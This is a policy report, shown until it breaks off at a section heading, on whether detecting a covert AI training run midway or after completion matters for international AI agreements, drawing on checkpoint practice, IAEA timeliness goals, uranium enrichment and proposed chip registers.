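# The value of detecting a covert AI training run midway versus after completion

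## Covert training runs, checkpoints and the moments at which a run can be caught

A covert training run is AI training that a party to an international agreement carries out in breach of its terms and hides from the other parties. No agreement limiting AI training is in force, but researchers have drafted several. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight of these drafts, all of which depend on some way of finding out who is cheating. A large run takes months, so the other parties could discover it at almost any point, from the purchase of the chips to long after the model has gone into service. Their remaining options depend heavily on when they discover it.

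### What an agreement would forbid, and why a party might cheat

Most proposals limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that compute is chosen because large-scale training needs big physical installations that outsiders can detect, and because inspectors can measure compute, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share.

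An agreement can ban all training runs above a certain number of FLOP, or it can allow large runs and forbid only secret ones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a US-Chinese agreement of the second kind, in which each side declares every run above a threshold in advance and accepts monitoring of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) combines the two approaches by banning runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval for runs from 10^22 FLOP upward.

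These rules also determine when a breach begins. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was trained openly and lawfully, and its developers published nearly every detail of the run. Training compute is commonly estimated by multiplying six operations by the number of weights in use (the numbers in a model that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. By this rule of thumb, the model's main training took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the thresholds of Scher and colleagues, the same run done in secret would have broken the approval rule within the first half percent of main training, and the outright ban a little before the halfway mark.

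The temptation to cheat is a prisoner's dilemma. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreed pause between two countries and gives each a payoff of 3.2 if it secretly advances while the other pauses, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. The figures are illustrative, and only their order matters here. Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival complies, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival cheats. So a government that does not want a lead may still cheat because it suspects that its rival already has. This is why Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that states will limit their own AI unless they can check on everyone else's.

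### A large run from start to finish

To start a run, a developer has to obtain chips, house and power them, and connect them so that they can all work on one model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the infrastructure company Lablup, describes the training of a model with 102 billion weights on 480 Nvidia B200 chips. Meta used up to 16,384 of the older H100 chips for its largest Llama 3 model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far at around four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one at twelve. A party that already owns a lawful cluster can skip this stage and use the cluster for a forbidden run.

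Main training, which developers call pre-training, takes most of the compute. In each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights so that the predictions would have been slightly better. The K2-Horizon flagship went through 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens.

The learning rate is a setting that affects how far each training step moves the weights. A high rate speeds progress but keeps the weights jittering, so developers lower it toward the end of training to let them settle. In two large models from 2026, this decay came very late. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained on 33 trillion tokens whose learning rate stayed at its peak for most of the run and fell to a tenth of that near the end. The K2-Horizon team kept the peak rate until the last step of main training. They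 then averaged four late copies of the model and lowered the rate to a tenth of its peak over another 1.1 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, the first part of a stage they call mid-training. A copy from the middle of either run therefore predates the decay, which matters when judging how capable a partial model is.

Post-training turns the raw model into a usable assistant or agent. For the K2-Horizon flagship, the team used reinforcement learning to train separate versions in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and training favors the attempts that score well. The team then merged the versions into one model and trained it further on worked demonstrations. These steps took 13.3 days in total. Deployment comes last, when the developer copies the weights to the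 machines that will run the model for users.

An interrupted run's fraction complete is the share of its planned training compute spent by the time it stops. The K2-Horizon flagship was close to 90% complete when main training ended, with tokens as a proxy for compute and post-training excluded.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training, from which training can resume. It contains the weights at that step and the optimizer state, which is the running averages that the training program uses to decide how to adjust each weight next. The optimizer state makes the file much larger than the model. A checkpoint of Lablup's 102-billion-weight model was about 1.3 terabytes, while the weights alone, at two bytes each, would need about 0.2. Training can continue without the optimizer state, though with some drawbacks. Nearly halfway through main training,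 the K2-Horizon team changed the mix of training text, discarded the optimizer state and resumed training, raising the learning rate from near zero back to its peak over 1,000 steps.

Developers save checkpoints because large runs often fail. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. The chips work in sync, so a single fault can halt the whole job, and any unsaved progress is lost. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery methods, says most training systems rely on checkpoints to recover. Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours during main training. Each save took about 18 seconds, and each crash lost an hour of work on average.

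Runs also go wrong without a hardware fault. The model's prediction error can jump suddenly, and the usual remedy is to go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again. The K2-Horizon team did this 40 times during the main training of its flagship model. DeepSeek also went back to earlier checkpoints, but the jumps recurred until engineers changed the training method.

The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, deleted most of the older ones, kept one from roughly every 5,000 steps, and had completed checkpoints copied automatically to Amazon's cloud storage. Interrupting a covert run that saved checkpoints this way would undo little of its progress. Cutting the power would destroy at most about 250 of 450,000 steps, less than 0.1% of main training, and routine copies would already be stored outside the training site. A violator could save less often, but with a breakdown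 every few hours, the lost work would soon add up.

### Four moments of detection

Before training starts, a covert project has chips, a building and a power supply, and probably some training text and a few small test models, but the forbidden model does not exist yet. The project may not have breached the agreement either, because an agreement that covers only training does not prohibit a data center full of idle chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) closes this gap by treating unauthorized data centers as violations, alongside unauthorized training.

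Midway through a training run, the chips are still running and the partly trained model is saved as a series of checkpoints. Shutting down the site stops the chips but does not remove checkpoints stored elsewhere, and anyone who has one may be able to finish the run on other chips.

After completion but before use, the violator has a full model. Completion here means the end of post-training, because the model is still raw before then. The finished weights of the K2-Horizon flagship, for example, take up 758 gigabytes. At this point there may be only a handful of copies, all held by the model's developers, and the chips that trained the model are available to run it.

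Once the model is in use, copies of it are running, possibly on many machines in many places. Its output, whether software, research results or something military, is also out in the world, and seizing every copy of the weights would not recover it.

A model can be used before its training ends. Developers test checkpoints throughout a run, and nothing prevents a violator from using a promising one while the run continues.

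### Detection time, response time and breakout time

Detection time is the period from the start of a violation until another party has evidence it will act on. Suspicion alone is not enough, since an analyst may spot an unexplained building in a satellite picture months before any government treats it as proof. Daley stresses that how much doubt a government will tolerate is a political judgment rather than a technical one.

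Response time is the period from detection until the run has stopped or someone has secured the model it produced. A protest note or a vote for sanctions does not end that period.

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to reach the capability the agreement forbids, counted from the decision to cheat. The timeline below uses invented numbers for a party that must first gather its chips, under an agreement that covers training but not chips.

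| Day | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The violator decides to cheat and begins to gather chips | Breakout time starts |
| 120 | Main training begins, and with it the violation | Detection time starts |
| 180 | Another party has evidence it will act on | Detection time ends at 60 days; response time starts |
| 200 | The run stops and the other parties secure its checkpoints | Response time ends at 20 days |
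| 240 | Post-training would have ended, with the forbidden capability reached | Breakout time would have ended at 240 days |

A response arrives in time if

delay before the violation starts + detection time + response time < breakout time.

Here the total is 120 + 60 + 20 = 200 days, which leaves 40 days to spare. With the same response time, detection would have come too late if it had taken 100 days or more. If the agreement had also banned gathering the chips, the violation would have started on day 0, giving the other parties 120 more days to notice it. In Gan's very similar condition for an agreed pause, the delay in detecting a secret advance plus the delay in responding must be shorter than the time the cheater needs to catch up with the leader. The leader in Gan's model responds by restarting its own program, so nobody has to stop the cheater's.

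The response time also affects how far training gets before the run stops. If the violator spends compute evenly over the 120 days of training, the run is 50% complete on the day of detection and 67% complete when it stops. That outcome counts as a success under the inequality, which places no value on the two-thirds-trained model and assumes that the other parties found every copy.

Evidence that exposes a covert training run could come from several sources. Intelligence agencies can use satellites, intercepted communications and informants. Sales records, customs data and location registries trace where the chips went. Inspectors can visit data centers and question staff. Some chips could log their own activity or send a report when someone uses them for forbidden work. Whistleblowers inside the project can come forward.

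People disagree about how much more valuable it is to catch a run midway than after it finishes. Daley argues that detection must leave time to act, and that news of a model already trained and copied is "information, not a warning." Some take the stricter view that midway is already too late, because a partial model is useful, easy to copy and possible to finish elsewhere, so controls must apply to chips before training starts. Others think detection is still valuable after completion, because the other parties can then prepare for the model, restrict its use and penalize the violator for building it.

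## The case that detection must leave time to act

A warning is valuable because its recipients can still act on it. While a covert run is under way, the other parties can demand access to the site, speed up their own programs, or threaten penalties that the violator can still avoid by stopping. Once the violator has trained and copied the model, none of these steps can prevent it from existing. Daley therefore describes a discovery at that point as information rather than a warning.

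The need for timely detection is hard to dispute for the US-Chinese agreement that Daley examines, which requires notice of large runs but sets no caps. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access to a site if the evidence pointed to a breach. If the parties discovered a violation of a cap late, they might still enforce the limit on later models, but the only benefit of a notice agreement is the notice itself, which the other side never receives if a violation is discovered late.

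Daley proposes three remedies, which shorten different parts of the delay. Attestation during training requires the hardware to produce regular proof of how it is being used while the run is under way. A rapid challenge process lets a party that suspects a violation demand answers quickly, rather than wait months for confirmation. Graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access, mean that governments do not have to devise a response after the evidence arrives.

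Wasil and colleagues cite precedents for the first two. START I, a US-Soviet arms treaty, provided for continuous monitoring of some facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can inspect at short notice when a member suspects a breach. The technical side of detection could also be fast at a site that outsiders already monitor. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*), a power meter outside the operator's control caught at least 87% of deliberately disguised runs within a day.

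### A standard from 1946

Wasil and colleagues ask for "early and reliable warning signs," by which they mean that detection is very likely and comes before the violator gains any meaningful unauthorized advantage in AI development. This test is stricter than Daley's, which a regime fails only if the violator, when caught, has already trained and copied the model. If a half-trained model is useful, a regime could catch a run weeks before completion and still fail Wasil and colleagues' test.

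They trace the idea to the first months of the nuclear age. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, advised the US State Department on how nations might keep atomic energy peaceful. It called for a plan with unambiguous danger signals, which "must flash early enough" for other nations to take appropriate action, alone or together. It also said that if the plan collapsed, a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure.

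The consultants began by looking for an inspection system that would provide security, but they came to believe that inspection could not meet this standard and gave up on it as the primary safeguard. As long as nations ran the dangerous plants themselves, they argued in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a ban that rested on good faith and policing would encourage secret evasion. They proposed to hand the dangerous stages of the work to an international organization. Any national plant of that kind would then have been a danger signal, whatever its stated purpose. The AI counterpart would be to put all large clusters under joint control, so that inspectors who found an unlisted one would not have to work out what it was computing.

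Governments did not adopt the plan. The nuclear safeguards that followed left the plants under national control and relied on inspectors, who needed to know how early they had to detect a violation to leave time to act.

### How nuclear inspectors put numbers on "early"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, began by asking how much material a weapon needs and how long it takes to turn that material into weapon parts.

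The current edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, from 2022, defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

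The answer to the second question is the conversion time, the time needed to turn a material into the metal components of a weapon. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic in assuming that the violator has already built the facilities, tested the processes and made the non-nuclear parts. They exclude the time for transport and final assembly.

In the 2001 edition, the IAEA derived deadlines for its inspectors from these estimates. It held that the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, and set three timeliness goals:

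| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or unirradiated mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times and significant quantities have not changed since then, but the 2022 edition no longer lists fixed timeliness goals. The IAEA now draws up a separate approach for each state, with targets such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a set period. Even in 2001, it allowed longer deadlines for states where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

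The first row of the table shows that the goals never guaranteed a timely warning. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have finished the components about three weeks before the next one. The IAEA relies partly on the risk of early detection to deter states from trying.

The deadlines also depend on inspectors having access. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and 17 months later Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of them, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

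### A conversion time for training runs

For AI, the nearest thing to a significant quantity is the smallest amount of training compute from which a forbidden capability cannot be excluded. The conversion time is then the time a violator needs to spend that compute and finish post-training:

conversion time = compute needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per day × utilization) + post-training time.

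Suppose that the forbidden capability takes 10^25 FLOP and that the violator has computing capacity equivalent to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 per day. If the chips reach 40% of that in practice, main training takes 29 days. Post-training took 13 days for the K2-Horizon flagship, and the same again here would bring the total to 42 days. If the violator first has to build a data center, that would add another four months, judging by the fastest construction so far.

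| What the violator already has | Time to a finished model |
|---|---|
| Money and plans, but no data center | About 160 days |
| 10,000 chips, installed and working | 42 days |
| The same chips and a half-trained checkpoint | 28 days |
| A raw model at the end of main training | 13 days |
| A finished model | None |

An inspectorate that followed the IAEA's practice would assume that the chips are in place and the software works, so it would plan around the second row. Detection and response together would have to take less than six weeks.

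This figure is much less stable than its nuclear counterpart. Ten times as many chips would cut main training in this example to about three days if the software scaled perfectly, whereas ten times as much plutonium would not make the first bomb ten times faster to build.

The time available also shrinks as computing capacity grows. Gan models a country that starts six months behind the leader and secretly advances while the leader observes an agreed pause. The country needs 12 months to catch up if it begins on the first day of the pause, but its growing stock of compute reduces this to 8.6 months if it begins after one year and 5.7 months if it begins after two. If the parties had agreed at the outset to detect violations within a year, they would meet that standard by detecting, after ten months, a violation that began one year into the pause. The cheater would already have caught up with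 the leader more than a month earlier. Gan concludes that a long agreement needs a response standard that tightens over time, an earlier planned restart or additional safeguards.

A compute cap also limits how early a violation can be detected, because a run is legal until it exceeds the cap. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) outlines a scheme in which inspectors check a sample of chips for saved copies of model weights. The scheme aims for a 90% chance of catching any large run within 30 days, and an inspectorate about the size of the IAEA could do this for runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. However, copies saved before a run exceeds the cap do not prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. The paper accepts this gap because a model trained with less than twice the permitted compute may be only slightly better than a legal one.

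In the example above, a run would reach a cap of 10^25 FLOP on day 29 and the model would be ready on day 42, so inspectors who needed 30 days to detect a breach would be too late. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the breach would begin on day 3, and detection 30 days later would leave about nine days to respond. An agreement meant to give warning therefore has to set its threshold well below the amount of compute its parties fear, or require notice before a run reaches the threshold.

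### The EU's duty to give notice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." As adopted in 2024, the Act presumed such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, as consolidated in July 2026, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met." Notice can therefore be due before the model meets the condition.

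Without the second trigger, the two weeks would run only from the crossing of the threshold, and the developer in the example could wait until day 43, one day after finishing the model. But a developer that commits its chips to the full run on day 0 already knows that it will cross the threshold, so its notice is due by day 14, when main training is about half complete and 28 days remain. Lawmakers had this kind of foresight in mind when they wrote in the Act's preamble that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute up front (*Recital 112*, published online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

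A government with a secret program would not send such a notice, and the Act does not require it to. The Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes those still in research or development, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Giving notice also does not oblige anyone to stop training.

Even so, a treaty could borrow the wording. If each party had to declare a run as soon as it knew that the run would cross the threshold, failing to declare the run would be a breach from the first days of training. Inspectors would still have to show that the run was going to cross the threshold, but they could do so beforehand from the number of chips and the planned schedule.

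### What the argument takes for granted

Early detection requires governments to let a rival monitor their computing while the work is in progress, and Daley concedes that they may be unwilling to reveal that much. The same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. A rival could learn from records of chip use how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government that fears this will restrict access, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying, so the rival demands more access. Daley warns that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder, because the tools that detect a forbidden run also extract more secrets from the same data.

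Talks have failed over access before. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. This was not their only disagreement, but the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required such inspections.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a similar conflict over timing. The inspecting side wants short delays, while the inspected side may prefer long ones to protect its secrets. One scheme in the paper could ease this conflict by using special hardware to encrypt the data leaving a cluster, including a finished model. The developer cannot decrypt the data without the inspecting side's cooperation, so inspectors could complete their checks after training but before the developer can use the model.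 The scheme works only where the hardware is installed, so it would not help against a secret site.

Warning may also be hardest to obtain when a lead could be decisive, which is when it matters most. The country in front would then have little reason to accept monitoring that helps its rival react. Daley expects both countries to value warning if neither believes that a small lead will become a lasting monopoly.

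Even if the parties agree and the warning comes, the argument depends on someone acting on it in time. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*), but a referral does not itself stop a violation.

Acting must also be worth it for the country that receives the warning. In Gan's example, restarting its own AI program recovers 1.2 in strategic value, which outweighs the 0.8 lost to extra spending and extra risk of catastrophe, so the threat to restart is credible. With the other figures unchanged, a country that cared more than three times as much about survival for its own sake would stay paused even after a warning.

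When the threat is credible, imperfect detection can deter cheating. With Gan's payoffs of 3.2 for undetected cheating, 2.5 for a mutual pause and 1.0 for the race that follows timely detection, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. At that level, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. Late discovery does not deter cheating in this model, but only because Gan rules out punishment after a successful breakout.

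The argument also assumes that stopping a run denies the violator most of what it wanted. Inspectors who recover diverted plutonium undo the violator's progress, although a country that keeps a stock of enriched uranium has already done much of the work of making a bomb. But in the training example, a violator stopped halfway through main training would still be 28 days from a finished model if it kept its latest checkpoint and found another 10,000 chips. The early warning would have gained the other parties only the time that the violator spent looking for chips.

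## The case that catching a run midway is already too late

The violator in the last example lost its site but kept its checkpoint, and it needed only another 10,000 chips to finish the model. Some researchers conclude that governments should control the chips, since a violator that cannot assemble them cannot produce a checkpoint.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, have turned this idea into a full draft treaty. They want governments to step in before anyone has trained a dangerous model, partly because inspectors can check for training more easily than for misuse. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so it looks different from outside. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to monitor what people do with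 it, which is more invasive and may not work. The draft requires governments to halt any forbidden run they discover, so Scher and colleagues still see value in stopping a run midway, but they designed most of the provisions to take effect before a run begins.

### The lesson from uranium enrichment

Nuclear experts have long known that a country can do most of the work of making bomb material before it does anything forbidden. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for power reactors usually contains up to 5%, and weapons material about 90%. An enrichment plant splits its feed into an enriched product and a depleted waste stream called tails. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

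SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets closer to pure in either one. Since no uranium disappears, F = P × (p − t) ÷ (f − t), and T = F − P.

Producing a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 SWU, assuming tails of 0.3%. The table shows the process stage by stage, with the same tails throughout. The last column assumes a plant that takes a year to produce the kilogram.

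| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at this level | Share of the work done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 218 kg | 0% | 365 days |
| 5% | 19 kg | 71% | 105 days |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% | 35 days |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% | 9 days |
| 90% | 1 kg | 100% | None |

The early stages of uranium enrichment take most of the work because they remove most of the unwanted atoms. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment there are 19, and at 60% fewer than one. A country that enriches uranium to 5% for ordinary reactor fuel has therefore done more than two-thirds of the enrichment work needed for a bomb without breaking any rule.

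A training run has no such curve, because a run that is 50% complete still needs the other half of its compute. The resemblance appears once the chips are included. The violator in the last section that started with only money and plans needed about 160 days to finish its model, including about 120 to build the data center. Roughly 74% of that time had passed by the first day of training, 83% by halfway through main training, and 92% by the end of it. These are shares of time, not work, and they would differ for a slower or faster builder. Still, the longest step came before the run, and a company with a lawful cluster has already completed it.

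### Iran's missing stock

The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% when Israel began its strikes in June 2025. Completing the last 2% of the enrichment work would yield enough material for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. The agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations on June 12, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

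A year later, in June 2026, the IAEA's board passed a resolution calling on Iran to urgently declare its remaining uranium stock. The United States, Britain, France and Germany submitted the resolution, according to The News International's *UN nuclear watchdog calls on Iran to grant full nuclear access* (2026). By September, the IAEA said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" over the material, meaning it no longer had an unbroken record of the uranium's location and quantity. Iran replied that the war had made inspections impossible (Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026) covers both positions). Without access to the bombed sites, the agency could not verify how much of the stock had survived or whether Iran had moved it.

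IAEA inspectors had measured Iran's stock of enriched uranium as it grew, but Iran already had material close to weapons grade when the crisis came. Bombing could damage the plants, but it could not reveal where the uranium was. Governments that shut down a covert data center could likewise be left looking for its checkpoints.

Uranium is easier to recover than a model checkpoint. If inspectors find all 440 kilograms, they will know from the weight that nothing is missing. A checkpoint can be copied to ten places, and seizing nine of the copies achieves almost nothing. Physics also fixes the amount of separative work a bomb requires, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

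Chips are more like uranium than checkpoints are, because nobody can duplicate a chip by copying a file. Each chip has a serial number and can be in only one building at a time, so inspectors can count chips in a way that they will never be able to count checkpoints.

### A register of chips

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would give inspectors that count. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every government would have to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, move them all into declared facilities and submit a register of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would be treated as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.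 Chip factories would also be monitored so that new chips went straight onto the register.

Owners of the declared facilities could keep running existing models there. Anyone who wanted to train a new one with more than 10^22 FLOP would first have to hand over the training code, give inspectors access to the data and estimate the total compute. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectorate could ask for checkpoints during training and order a pause if it saw worrying behavior.

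The draft sets a separate limit on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans new runs, and had published the weights of many of them. Because no treaty could recover the published weights, Scher and colleagues would let people use these models but ban any further training of them, including fine-tuning, that takes more than 10^23 FLOP.

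The draft uses a figure of 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the amount of compute at which new runs are banned. Larger clusters would reach it much faster, and the draft's appendix gives a timetable for finding the largest ones first. The times below assume lower-precision arithmetic and higher utilization than the earlier examples, so each chip does about two and a half times as much work per day.

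| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Authorities should have found all clusters above this size by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

These figures are the best evidence for putting chips first. A cluster of 10,000 chips would pass the limit in a little over a day. The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated caught most disguised runs within a day, so even it would barely give warning before then. It also works only at sites that inspectors already know about. They would have no realistic chance of catching a run at a secret site of that size before it passed the limit.

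The timetable also allows some clusters to reach the limit before authorities are due to find them. A cluster of just over 1,000 chips would need about 12 days to reach the limit, and authorities should have found it by day 10. But a cluster of 900 chips could reach the limit in 13 days, and the deadline for finding it is day 100. A cluster of 90 chips could reach the limit in about 130 days, long before its two-year deadline.

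A model trained in breach of the agreement gets less attention than the hardware. Any government that discovers a forbidden run must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the inspectorate's approval. If a dispute follows, the council that governs the agreement can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other governments may sabotage the project or seize or destroy its chips. None of these remedies mentions the model's weights. That is consistent with a plan to prevent such models from existing, but it gives the other parties little guidance if one does.

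Scher and colleagues considered an even stricter plan, in which governments would scrap existing AI chips and dismantle the industry that makes them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of the AI they already have, and because they expect monitoring to work. Keeping the chips shortens the breakout time, because a government that expelled the inspectors would have its registered clusters ready to use. The draft reduces this danger by concentrating chips in places where other countries can watch them and, if necessary, disable them.

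### Small clusters joined over the internet

Developers could try to get around a limit of 16 chips per cluster by using many clusters together. In distributed training, separate groups of chips each work on part of the training data and exchange results over a network. The draft already counted chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, so this would have been illegal, but it would have been harder to prove. If inspectors found one small group of chips, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

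MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks, based on published experiments with distributed training. The simulation led MIRI to add a second limit, under which a cluster would also have to be registered if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips with a lot of memory for their speed reach this limit before the one on computing power, so fewer of them fit into an unregistered cluster.

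MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites. Technicians would have to visit each of the tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report the project. Inspectors who found one site might also be able to trace its connections to others. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation would stay secret. That conclusion rests on a simulation that extrapolates to sizes nobody has tried, and a violator that needed a smaller model would need fewer sites.

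### Counting chips or looking for buildings

Instead of tracking chips, governments could search for secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend some of both but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. A hidden data center may be hard to find, and as distributed training improves, a violator can spread its chips over many buildings too ordinary to attract an analyst's attention. Chips are also closer to what the agreement is meant to control, since a data center matters only because of the chips inside it.

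Small data centers are much harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these have large power connections and give off a lot of heat. They are unsure about data centers with 1,000 and expect detection to be difficult below 100. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so the electricity use of 1,000 could be mistaken for that of a small neighborhood or a modest factory.

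The chip supply chain has far fewer places to inspect. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few dozen sites could record nearly every new AI chip before it reached a customer. China's growing domestic industry complicates this, but it also depends on large factories that are hard to hide.

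Scher and Thiergart see two ways to track chips after they leave the factory. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Alternatively, servers around the world could send signals to each chip and measure the delay in its replies, which limits how far away the chip can be. That would spare governments the visits, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

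A government could train a forbidden model in a registered data center, and tracking the chips' location would not reveal it. Scher and Thiergart therefore also want operators to account for their chips' time. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work to check the records, then calculate whether the unexplained hours were enough for a forbidden run. Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips, so that they can still be used to answer users' questions but cannot easily train a large model together. Chip tracking narrows the search to chips missing from the register, but inspectors would still need to detect training runs at known sites.

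### Smaller runs leave less to find

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the statement that many of them took "considerably less", notes that the total includes post-training, and calls this very bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replies that the statement covers only most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more.

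Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has similarly warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss some capable models, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026, the company has recommended 10^25 FLOP instead, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

A violator benefits from smaller runs because it can use fewer chips, finish sooner or do some of each. At the speeds assumed in the last section, a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 120 days takes about 24,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies can probably find a data center of that size fairly easily. If better methods bring the same capability within reach of 10^25 FLOP, the violator needs only 2,400 chips for a run of the same length, and the data center might go unnoticed. If it uses all 24,000, main training takes 12 days, and any detection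 method that needs a month is too slow to catch it midway.

This weakens the case for relying on detection midway, but it also weakens chip tracking. If a register misses 5,000 chips, those are too few to train a dangerous model that takes 24,000, but they are enough for two secret runs if the same model takes 2,400. Scher and colleagues recognize the problem, and their draft also bans research that would make training more efficient. They estimate that compute requirements have been falling threefold each year, and at that rate their limit of 16 chips would eventually have to cover ordinary consumer computers. A research ban is much harder to verify than a chip count, because a handful of people can improve an algorithm with equipment that nobody would think to inspect.

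### Some chips will always be missing

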